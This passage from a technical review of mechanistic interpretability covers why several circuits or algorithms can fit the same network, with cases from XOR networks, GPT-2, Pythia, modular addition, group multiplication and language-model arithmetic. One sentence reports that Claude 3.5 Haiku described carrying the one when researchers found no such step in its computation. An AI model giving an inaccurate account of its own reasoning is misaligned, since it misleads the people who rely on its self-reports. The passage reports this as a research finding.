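Setting A to 1 makes the network output 1 whatever the input. The circuit {B} leaves A out, so it predicts that the output will still follow X, which is wrong when X is 0. Setting A to 0 doesn't change the network's output, because B still carries the value of X, but {A} predicts an output of 0 even when X is 1. Only {A, B} is right in every row.

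Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion also favours {A, B}, as it favoured the union of the two identical circuits in their toy case. Their minimality criterion keeps both parts, but the smallest-circuit rule does not.

The example is a case of *overdetermination*, in which each of several causes is enough to produce the effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this from *underspecification*, in which many models fit the same data because the researcher allows too many kinds of model. Restricting the permitted explanations helps with underspecification, but overdetermination requires more varied interventions. If some candidate fits the network exactly, adding interventions can only shrink the set of exact fits. A researcher can try every intervention when there are two parts, but in a large network a second pathway may operate only on certain prompts, and nobody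 knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

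They followed two common research strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then work out what its parts compute. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, removing all other neurons and connections, and kept those that computed XOR without error. For each circuit they kept, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates. A reading had to divide each neuron's activations into 0s and 1s so that the neuron behaved like a gate acting on the neurons that feed it.

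The second strategy begins with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is on and that the two inputs are not both on. The other checks whether only the first input is on or only the second is. For each algorithm, they tried every way of matching its intermediate steps to groups of neurons and kept the matches with an IIA of 1.

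| What they counted in the XOR network | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR without error | 85 |
| Logic-gate readings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Algorithms with an IIA of 1, out of two tried | 2 |
| Places in the network where one of the two fits perfectly | 159 |

The first strategy therefore produced 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations for networks they trained on single logic gates without noise in the inputs. The average network had 52 perfect circuits and 2.7 algorithms with an IIA of 1, and each algorithm fitted in about 2.8 places.

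As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing, and those for the first strategy are underestimates because the team skipped the densest circuits to save time. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one place where an algorithm fitted, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit.

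The totals are less alarming once we look at how the explanations differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in another of their XOR networks. Some readings differ because a neuron's activation is continuous and the cut-off between 0 and 1 can go in more than one place. One neuron computes "not both inputs" with a cut-off of −0.003 and "neither input" with a cut-off of 0.321.

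Other readings differ only on combinations of values that never occur. This circuit's output neuron takes input from two neurons, P and Q. One reading is that it computes "not P", and another is that it computes "Q and not P". These disagree only if P and Q are both 0, which does not happen for any XOR input. Forcing both neurons to 0 could show which reading is better, as setting A to 1 did in the two-pathway example. Two of the algorithms that fit this network use the same neurons in the same roles, except that what is labelled 0 in one is labelled 1 in the other.

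Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition covers both trivial relabelling and serious disagreement. Their two hand-picked XOR algorithms are a more serious case because they use different intermediate steps. Both passed the strictest test of causal alignment in common use.

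It is harder to say whether the problem is as bad in useful models. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained one network on several gates at once, though the number levelled off after four gates. A language model performs many tasks with the same weights, which might reduce the number of explanations for each task. But language models are also far larger, and the number of explanations rose steeply with network size.

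The team also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209 that worked. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209.

### Two GPT-2 circuits with few shared edges

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for two that differ as much as possible. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 small in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They divided the model into about 32,500 edges and trained a mask that selects which edges to keep. The training rewarded circuits that were accurate and small, and whose removal stopped the rest of the model from doing the task. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for each edge reused from the first.

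On the indirect-object task, this gave circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time. The two share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. Without the penalty, two searches that differed only in their random starting point gave an overlap of 18.5 per cent. Results were similar on other standard tasks, mostly grammatical ones, with overlaps between 5 and 11 per cent and accuracies above 91 per cent.

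Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several distinct mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation, unlike the backup heads described earlier, which seemed to matter only after an ablation. They reject what they call the *functional anisotropy hypothesis*, the usually unstated assumption that a model performs each function through one privileged mechanism.

Chen and colleagues' results do not fit the idea of independent pathways very well. In the two-pathway network, deleting A leaves B working. When they deleted the first circuit from GPT-2 small and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, which is no better than guessing between two names. Yet the part they kept included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the thousands of edges outside both circuits disrupt the second circuit when the first is missing.

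There is evidence that a few shared edges matter a great deal. Over 20 searches with the penalty, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues present this as a failure to converge on a common core. But when they intersected the circuits from independent searches until 11 edges were left, the resulting circuit still scored over 90 per cent, and reducing it to three edges still gave 86.7 per cent.

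The three edges form a chain from the prompt to the first MLP, then to head 10.7, then to the output. This head is the copy suppressor, which lowers the logit of "Mary" in the full model, so it is strange that it produces the right answer almost by itself here. This probably happens because the three-edge circuit cuts off the inputs that control the head's attention. The head should then attend about equally to every word and lower the logit of each. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so "John" would lose more. If that is right, the circuit uses the head in a way that the full model does not, and it would be behaviourally faithful on most prompts without being mechanistically faithful.

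Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are dispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. Since removing one edge already breaks the chain, the drop after removing a second must involve something else that these edges do.

They also tried forbidding all three edges during the search, which then found no circuit for the whole task with an accuracy above 80 per cent. The search succeeded when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. This suggests that some of the multiplicity comes from treating different problems as one task. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite similar evidence from Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that different sentence templates for this task give systematically different circuits.

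A more demanding objective also led searches to more similar circuits. Chen and colleagues ran a different search method with two objectives. When the objective rewarded only choosing the right name, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4 per cent. When it required matching the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34 per cent. They attribute the increase to edges that preserve the model's output in general and have little to do with the task. They may be right, but a circuit that chooses the right name while getting the other probabilities wrong is a weaker candidate for how the model computes its answer.

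### Why different circuits can give the same answer

Chen and colleagues support their experiments with a counting argument. They assume that each edge $e$ makes a roughly fixed contribution $\mathbf{J}_e(x)$ to the logits on prompt $x$, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. If the model has $E$ edges, there are $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits with $s$ edges. Suppose that no edge contributes more than $B$ to any logit, that the test prompts produce $D$ logits in total, and that we ignore differences smaller than $\delta$. The number of results that we can tell apart is then at most

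$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}.$$

If there are more circuits than noticeably different sets of logits, at least two circuits must give nearly the same logits. If there are many more, some such pair will also have few edges in common. Small differences in the logits don't affect accuracy when the right answer's logit leads by a wide enough margin.

The argument makes non-uniqueness plausible, but it shows only that two circuits match each other, and both could be inaccurate. To conclude that both are accurate, Chen and colleagues assume that the logits of any circuit they consider stay close to those of the full model, which is much of what they needed to prove.

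The guarantee also stops holding when there are enough prompts, because each new logit multiplies the number of possible results while the number of circuits stays the same. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small and at most $2^{156}$ circuits. Even if each logit could take only two distinguishable values, 156 logits would allow as many results as there are circuits. The experiments divide the model more finely, into 32,500 edges, which extends the guarantee but still leaves a limit. Testing circuits on more prompts and more of the output is therefore one way to reduce the number that pass.

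### Different circuits, same computation

Low overlap between circuits' edges may not mean that a model has several mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with a copying task. Niu also co-wrote *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. In the task, a model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, and it should continue with the target. The words have no meaningful connection, so the experimenters can replace common words with rare ones without changing the task.

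The study sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition with words from all four. For each condition, it ran an automatic search three times on each of five Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits.

The circuits found for rare and common words differed, but most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with word frequency. Circuits for the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits for different bands in all five models, and circuits for rare words were bigger in the four larger models. In the largest model, though, the average overlap was 38.5 per cent for two circuits for the same band and 36.6 per cent for two circuits for different bands. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the edges that seemed specific to one band turned up in all three searches for that band.

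The main test was whether band-specific edges help most with their own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with a core of edges found in every condition, added the edges specific to one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on each band. The added edges helped almost as much with other bands as with their own, so those for rare words also improved accuracy on common words. Their *transfer efficiency*, the average gain on the other bands as a percentage of the gain on their own, ranged from 81 per cent in the smallest model to 97 per cent in the largest.

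The team call this *phantom specialization* because the circuits look specialised but their differences do not correspond to different computations. Edges found in every condition recovered between 14 and 71 per cent of the circuits' accuracy. The larger set of edges found in most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal activations between frequency bands also indicated that the model represents rare and common words interchangeably for this task.

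A negative result like this is only convincing if the tests could have found a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, each signalled by a cue. Under one rule, the model had to copy from the prompt, and under the other it had to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules. The tests behind the negative result were then run on these six models, and they found differences in both the structure and function of the circuits.

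The way researchers score a circuit can hide all this. If a circuit includes one edge from a head that sends its output to 50 later components, *edge-level* scoring keeps that edge and replaces the values on the other 49, while *source-level* scoring keeps all 50 because the head is in the circuit. Source-level scoring raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points. It can also make different circuits look alike, because circuits that use different edges from the same heads become identical when every edge from those heads is kept. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that most earlier comparisons of circuits used source-level scoring.

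The overlap between Chen and colleagues' two indirect-object circuits is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The circuits have 64 per cent of their heads, MLPs and other nodes in common, but each uses around 70 per cent of all the nodes, and two random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 54 per cent.

The searches in "Many Circuits, One Mechanism" made one decision per edge for the whole text, so they could not detect specialisation at particular word positions or in features within a component. The transfer test could also miss advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the model. The main experiments used copying, which is an unusually simple task. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results for structure and transfer, but did not include the other tests.

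The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues show that many sets of edges can produce the right answer, and Bayat Makou and colleagues show that different sets of edges can be incomplete samples of one computation. To find out how many mechanisms there are, researchers would have to run each of Chen and colleagues' circuits on prompts that were not used to find it, and swap activations between the circuits, to see whether they ever respond differently.

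### When several explanations are a problem

Sometimes the choice between explanations makes no difference. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but predict the same motion, so no experiment could tell them apart. Two readings of a network that differ only in which value they call 0 are even more alike than these two formulations.

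Redundant copies of one mechanism are harmless for some purposes. In the two-pathway network, studying either {A} or {B} is enough to learn that the network copies its input. But deleting only one of them changes nothing, so someone who wants to stop the copying needs to know about both. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the accurate report is that either pathway suffices. Reporting only one hides the fact that the choice between them was arbitrary.

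Having several explanations is a serious problem only when they predict different behaviour. In the largest of the five Pythia models, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1 per cent on more common ones, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger, and it did not reappear in the agreement task. Even so, a researcher who tested only common words would have no reason to prefer the circuit that also works on rare ones. Mahale's accurate but mutually inconsistent circuits for the indirect-object task raise the same concern because they made different mistakes.

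One reply is that interpretability does not need unique explanations. On this view, a circuit is good enough if it lets us predict and change a model's behaviour, even if another circuit would work as well. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously and connect it with van Fraassen's view that the purpose of an explanation determines what counts as a good one. They add that anyone who gives this reply should state which predictions or changes they have in mind.

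"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" accepts much of this. It holds that a description of a network can be correct only relative to a purpose, but that once researchers have specified the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error, the network determines which explanations do best. Those who believe a network has one true algorithm need identifiability even more, because they cannot claim to have found that algorithm while other algorithms fit the evidence equally well.

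The pragmatic reply is convincing for the prompts and interventions that researchers have tested, because every surviving circuit makes the same predictions there and any of them will do. But people usually want an explanation so that they can predict what a model will do in untested situations, where the circuits' predictions may differ. Relying on one circuit can also be a problem for control, because switching off a behaviour requires knowing about every pathway that can produce it.

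Researchers can check for this by keeping several of the circuits that pass and comparing their predictions on new kinds of prompt. They don't need to decide first which explanation is true. If the circuits agree, the choice between them matters less, although all of them could still be wrong. If the circuits disagree, running the full model on those prompts will eliminate some of them.

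## Rival algorithms read from the same networks

Researchers can agree on which parts of a network matter and still disagree about what those parts compute. Several such disputes concern small networks trained on arithmetic, where researchers can test every input and read every weight.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition wraps round, so 10 + 3 makes 1 on a twelve-hour clock. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition and worked out an algorithm from the trained network. They were studying *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right.

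Their network places each number on a circle. For modulus $p$, the number $a$ becomes the point

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = 2\pi k/p,$$

where the whole number $k$ sets how far round the circle each step goes. The network then adds the two angles by means of identities such as

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$

and gives each candidate answer $c$ the logit $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the method got the name "Fourier multiplication algorithm" because these identities turn addition into multiplying sines and cosines, on several circles with different values of $k$.

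Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, renamed it the *clock* algorithm and argued that some networks use another. A transformer can multiply values from two positions through its attention weights, which depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues fixed those weights, so that the network could only add the two vectors and pass the result to an MLP. It still learned to add modulo 59. Their explanation, the *pizza* algorithm, starts from the midpoint of the two points:

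$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network therefore only needs to find the line nearest to the midpoint, which amounts to finding the right slice of a pizza. The resulting logit is about

$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b-c),$$

which is the clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The table shows three ways of making 4 on a twelve-hour clock, with $k = 1$.

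| Sum | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Clock's logit for 4 | Pizza's logit for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | 30°, 90° | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 6 + 10 | 180°, 300° | 240° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 + 11 | 150°, 330° | None (centre) | 1 | 0 |

The directions 60° and 240° lie on the same line, and doubling either gives 120°, the position of 4. The third sum fails because 5 and 11 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, although their sum is 8. Networks reduce the problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another. In the fixed-attention network, Zhong and colleagues measured an accuracy of 32.8 per cent when they kept only one circle and 91.4 per cent when they kept three.

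They used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. *Distance irrelevance* measures how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to its variation among all pairs. It should be low for a pizza, whose logit depends on the difference. *Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly a logit responds to the same small change in $E_a$ and in $E_b$. It should be high for a pizza, which uses only the average of the two.

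| | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |

"The Clock and the Pizza" reports that, when one circle at a time was isolated in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75 per cent. Across networks trained with intermediate amounts of attention, behaviour changed fairly sharply from one pattern to the other. These results cover only networks that arrange the numbers in circles, about a third of the accurate one-layer transformers trained for the paper.

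### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both kinds of network follow the same, more general procedure. They base it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how several remainders can together identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each neuron in a network gives less precise information than a remainder, placing the answer on a certain arc of a certain circle. Circles with different values of $k$ put the numbers in different orders, so a few arcs together leave only one possible answer.

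According to their theorem, the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For addition modulo 59, if each circle contributes at most 1 to a logit, the formula gives five randomly chosen circles at least a 90 per cent chance of putting the right answer's logit 0.5 or more above every other. Nanda and colleagues had found between three and eight circles.

At this level of description, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm, much as two programs can search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. Later the same group went further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks do not learn the clock at all in practice. They model the input to a first-layer neuron as

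$$\cos(wa + \phi^L) + \cos(wb + \phi^R),$$

where the offsets $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ vary between neurons. If the two offsets are equal in every neuron, each neuron's input is a weighted sum of $\cos wa + \cos wb$ and $\sin wa + \sin wb$. Those are the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, doubled. If the offsets are independent, the neurons need four coordinates instead of two, which still does not give the clock.

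Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Within a group of neurons that shared a value of $k$, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance and formed the pizza's disc. Across hundreds of trained networks, those with fixed attention had nearly the same distribution of offsets as those with ordinary attention.

This is strong evidence that the first-layer neurons of the supposed clock networks do not receive a finished sum of angles. But Zhong and colleagues also found that the logits of their two networks differed in how much they depended on the difference $a-b$. A researcher has reason to keep the two descriptions separate when predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong, but can use the general one to describe what all such networks have in common.

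### Matrices or cosets

Addition modulo $p$ is an example of a *group*, a set of elements with a rule for combining them in which every element has an inverse. The rearrangements of a row of cards also form a group, where combining two means doing one and then the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine group elements and proposed a general form of the clock algorithm. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated this set-up for rearrangements of five and six cards and reached a different conclusion.

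For example, there are six possible ways to rearrange three cards. One, $y$, swaps the cards in positions 1 and 2. Another, $x$, swaps those in positions 2 and 3. Doing $y$ and then $x$ moves the first card to position 3, the second to position 1, and the third to position 2. The network has to pick this result, written $xy$, out of the six.

Chughtai and colleagues' account relies on *representation theory*, which studies how to write group elements as matrices so that multiplying matrices combines the elements. The six rearrangements of three cards correspond to the six rotations and reflections that leave an equilateral triangle looking the same. On their account, the network looks up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(xy)$, and scores each candidate $z$ by

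$$\mathrm{tr}\big[\rho(xy)\,\rho(z^{-1})\big],$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the example, the right answer scores 2. The two other rotations (counting the one that moves nothing) score −1, and the three reflections score 0.

Stander and colleagues' account needs no matrices. In it, each neuron detects whether a statement such as "the card from position 1 ends in position 3" is true. The rearrangements that make this statement true form a *coset*. The rearrangements that leave that card in position 1 form a smaller group within the group (a *subgroup*), and following each of them with a swap of positions 1 and 3 produces the coset.

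The neuron performs the test by subtracting one position code from another. Suppose that it codes positions 1, 2 and 3 as 2, 0 and −2. From $y$ it receives, with a minus sign, the code for where card 1 goes first, which is position 2. From $x$ it receives the code for the position whose card will move to position 3, which is also position 2. The two codes cancel, so the neuron outputs zero. The neuron for the statement "card 1 ends in position 1" gets 2 − 0 = 2, so it fires and lowers the logits of the answers that would make the statement true. For "card 1 ends in position 2", the result is −2. These neurons use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, so a partner neuron with the signs reversed detects this mismatch. Once the network has ruled out the false statements for every card, only one answer remains.

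### Evidence that fits both accounts

Both groups had causal evidence. Chughtai and colleagues had removed parts of the network to show that its performance depended mostly on the components they identified. Stander and colleagues measured how constant each neuron's input was within the cosets of some subgroup. More than 99.2 per cent of neurons showed this pattern to some degree, and most of those showed it almost perfectly. Removing the neurons that lacked the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks they trained on five cards.

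The ablations do not distinguish between the two accounts, because the neurons that matter fit both. Chughtai and colleagues found that the logits follow the traces their algorithm would compute, but Stander and colleagues prove that counting shared cosets can produce the same correlation. They also found no sign that the network stores or multiplies the matrices, apart from a one-number representation that only records whether a rearrangement is odd or even. They took this as evidence for the coset account and designed further interventions to test it.

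In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and {0}, so it has no cosets that would be useful to a network.

| Intervention | Accuracy, five cards | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
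| Swap the vectors for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention had the same kind of effect on networks that cannot be using cosets. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value had improved the original network's predictions, and Stander and colleagues had emphasized this result because the matrix account gave no reason to expect it. Wu and colleagues explain it without cosets. ReLU turns $u$ into $(u + |u|)/2$. The $u/2$ parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so switching to $|u|$ roughly doubles the useful signal.

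Different results from the interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the actual results do little to confirm it, because a network using another algorithm would pass the same tests. Stander and colleagues warn that several theories can fit the same observations, and they say these experiments made them confident. The comparison with addition modulo 53 is an easy check for other researchers to copy. Before counting a successful intervention as support for an algorithm, they can try it on a network known to work differently.

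### A third account and its proof

Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier groups had missed. The matrices move a small set of vectors among themselves. For three cards, these could be the vectors $b_1, b_2, b_3$ from the centre of the triangle to its corners. Each ordered pair of corners has a neuron (or several that act as one), and together they give candidate $z$ the score

$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top \rho(z)\, b'\ \mathrm{ReLU}\big[b^\top \rho(x)\, a - a^\top \rho(y)\, b'\big],$$

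where $a$ is a fixed vector that all the neurons share.

The term $b^\top\rho(x)a$ explains what both earlier groups saw. It is a weighted sum of the entries of the matrix $\rho(x)$, as Chughtai and colleagues' account requires. It also takes only three values, one for each corner that the inverse of $x$ could move $b$ to, so it is constant on cosets. Each group had correctly described a property of single neurons, but neither had worked out exactly how the neurons combine to give the answer.

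A reader can check the formula by hand for three cards. If $a$ has dot products of 1, 0 and −1 with the three corners, the right answer scores 2 and the other five score 0.5 or −1. These scores are the same whichever two rearrangements the network combines.

The third account also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one representation of the five-card group much more often than another, although both use matrices of the same size. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

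To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method from Gross and colleagues (2024) and the one that Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated most promising. (Jaburi is also one of Wu's co-authors.) Such a proof guarantees a minimum accuracy with less work than testing every input. For five cards, the brute-force method runs the network on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. A compact proof takes a shorter route:

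1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Work out the smallest margin by which the idealised network favours the right answer over any other.
3. Use the two sets of weights to limit how far the real network's logits could depart from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

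If the idealised network favours the right answer by a margin of 5, the proof covers that input pair when the error in comparing logits is at most 3, but not when the error could be 6, even if the real network answers correctly. On the third account, every input pair has the same margin, so step 2 needs only one run of the idealised network.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card group. They proved a mean accuracy of 100 per cent by brute force, in 2.20 seconds per network. Using the third account, they proved a mean lower bound on accuracy of 50.4 per cent in 0.75 seconds per network. This bound was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks (at least 95 per cent for 45 of them) and zero for most of the rest. The coset account gave a bound of zero for every network, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the matrix account either.

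Many of the failures occurred because the vector $a$ differed between neurons or because some of the pairs of corners were missing. Excluding these networks left 55, with a mean bound of 91.7 per cent. All 100 networks had the two properties that the earlier groups described, so a researcher who stopped at those properties would have had no reason to suspect that half the networks worked differently from the rest.

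A high bound is good evidence for an explanation. Step 3 compares weights as well as outputs, so an idealised network that gave the right answers by an unrelated method would usually fail. But a high bound would not show that the explanation is unique, since another could give an equally high bound in the same time. A bound of zero is harder to interpret, because someone has to turn the informal explanation into an idealised network, and Wu and colleagues admit that their version of the coset account may have been too pessimistic.

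### Three accounts of 36 + 59

Language models learn addition along with everything else, and researchers have explained how in at least three ways.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with a *bag of heuristics*. They found a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or a number with a certain remainder, and raise the logits of the answers that fit. For 36 + 59, one neuron might raise the logits of answers between 80 and 100, and another might raise those of answers that end in 5. No single neuron computes the sum, but more of them raise the logit of 95 than of any other number.

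Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models represent numbers on a *helix*, which combines a straight line with several circles. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises their evidence that the models add by turning the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$. They propose that the models do this with the clock algorithm, which adds the two numbers' angles on each circle. On a circle that repeats every 10, the numbers 36 and 59 lie at 216° and 324°. These add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. On a circle that repeats every 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

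The third account comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a substitute model built from learned features. One pathway estimates that the answer is around 92. Another has features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which give a last digit of 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, but they found no such step.

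These accounts overlap a good deal. Suppose a neuron's input is $\cos(2\pi(s-5)/10)$, where $s$ is the sum. After ReLU, the neuron is active when the sum ends in 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7, and most active when it ends in 5. Someone who lists the prompts that activate it will report a heuristic about last digits, while someone who fits a wave to it will report one coordinate of a circle. A similar wave that repeats every 100 would look like a heuristic about the size of the answer. Anthropic's two pathways also resemble a 2024 finding by Zhou and colleagues, reported in *Close enough?*, that low-frequency waves approximate the size of the answer and high-frequency waves handle modular arithmetic.

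*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) adds evidence for the circles. It trained linear *probes*, which try to read a quantity off the activations, on addition problems in a Llama model. From about layer 15 onwards, the probes could read the sum's position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 20. They showed similar patterns on questions about hours, months and weekdays. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and we would also expect information about last digits under the heuristic account.

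The accounts differ more seriously on how the two numbers combine. In the clock algorithm, one operation handles every pair of last digits. Anthropic's features for 6 and 9 look more like one entry in a table of sums. Damaging that entry should disrupt 36 + 59 and 16 + 49 but not 37 + 58, whereas damaging the operation that combines the angles should affect sums with many different last digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they did not isolate this operation, so their evidence is stronger for the helix than for the clock. A table could also take positions on a helix as input and return another position as output.

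*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier research into algorithmic and heuristic camps, and offers a layer-by-layer account of addition in a Llama model to connect them. The first two accounts can be compared directly because both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, whose weights are public. Only Anthropic can check whether Claude's table entries lie on a helix, because Claude's weights are private.

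### When two explanations are the same

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) offers a definition that helps with these disputes. Two explanations are *interpretively equivalent* if every network that fits one also fits the other. The explanations can use different words or parts, but applying the definition requires choosing how much detail counts. Sun and Toneva found that ignoring the level of detail altogether leads to absurd results.

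They also give a test, *congruity*, for whether two networks work in the same way, which does not require specifying what that way is. They make variants of each network by altering components outside the circuit, assuming that this does not change how the network does the task. They then check whether each variant's activations are closer to its parent's than to the other network's. The score is 0 if the variants are always closer to their parents, and 1 if they are equally likely to be closer to either network.

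The first trial used small transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs for this, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks from each, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Networks made from the same program scored high against one another. Networks made from different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, and sorting networks scored 0.01 against counting networks. On the indirect-object task, earlier researchers had reported one circuit for GPT-2 models and another for Pythia models. The average scores there were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

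The test works only if someone has already found the right circuit. If a supposedly irrelevant component contributes to the computation, altering it changes the method that the variants were meant to preserve. The test also compares activations, and two networks could have similar activations but process them differently. Finally, it checks whether different networks work in the same way, so it can't settle the dispute about the card-shuffling networks, which concerned rival explanations of the same networks.

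The definition is more useful than the test in that dispute. The matrix and coset accounts are not equivalent. Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm includes the clock as a special case, so it could apply to addition modulo 53, where a coset account cannot. Wu and colleagues also prove that a neuron can have either property without the other. The trained five-card networks have both, so examining them for either property could not show which account was better.

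Whether the clock and pizza algorithms are equivalent depends on how much detail an explanation must give. They are equivalent if it need only specify that each circle narrows down the answer, but not if it must also specify how the logits depend on $a-b$.

For language models, the heuristic account fits more possible networks than the trigonometric one. A network with an arbitrary table of last digits, including a few wrong entries, would still be a bag of heuristics, but it would not be adding angles. This makes the trigonometric account easier to refute and more informative if it is true. A fair test would be to remove the neurons in GPT-J that respond to one pair of last digits and see whether the errors stay limited to that pair or spread to its neighbours on the circle.

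## Algorithms that fit networks unable to perform them

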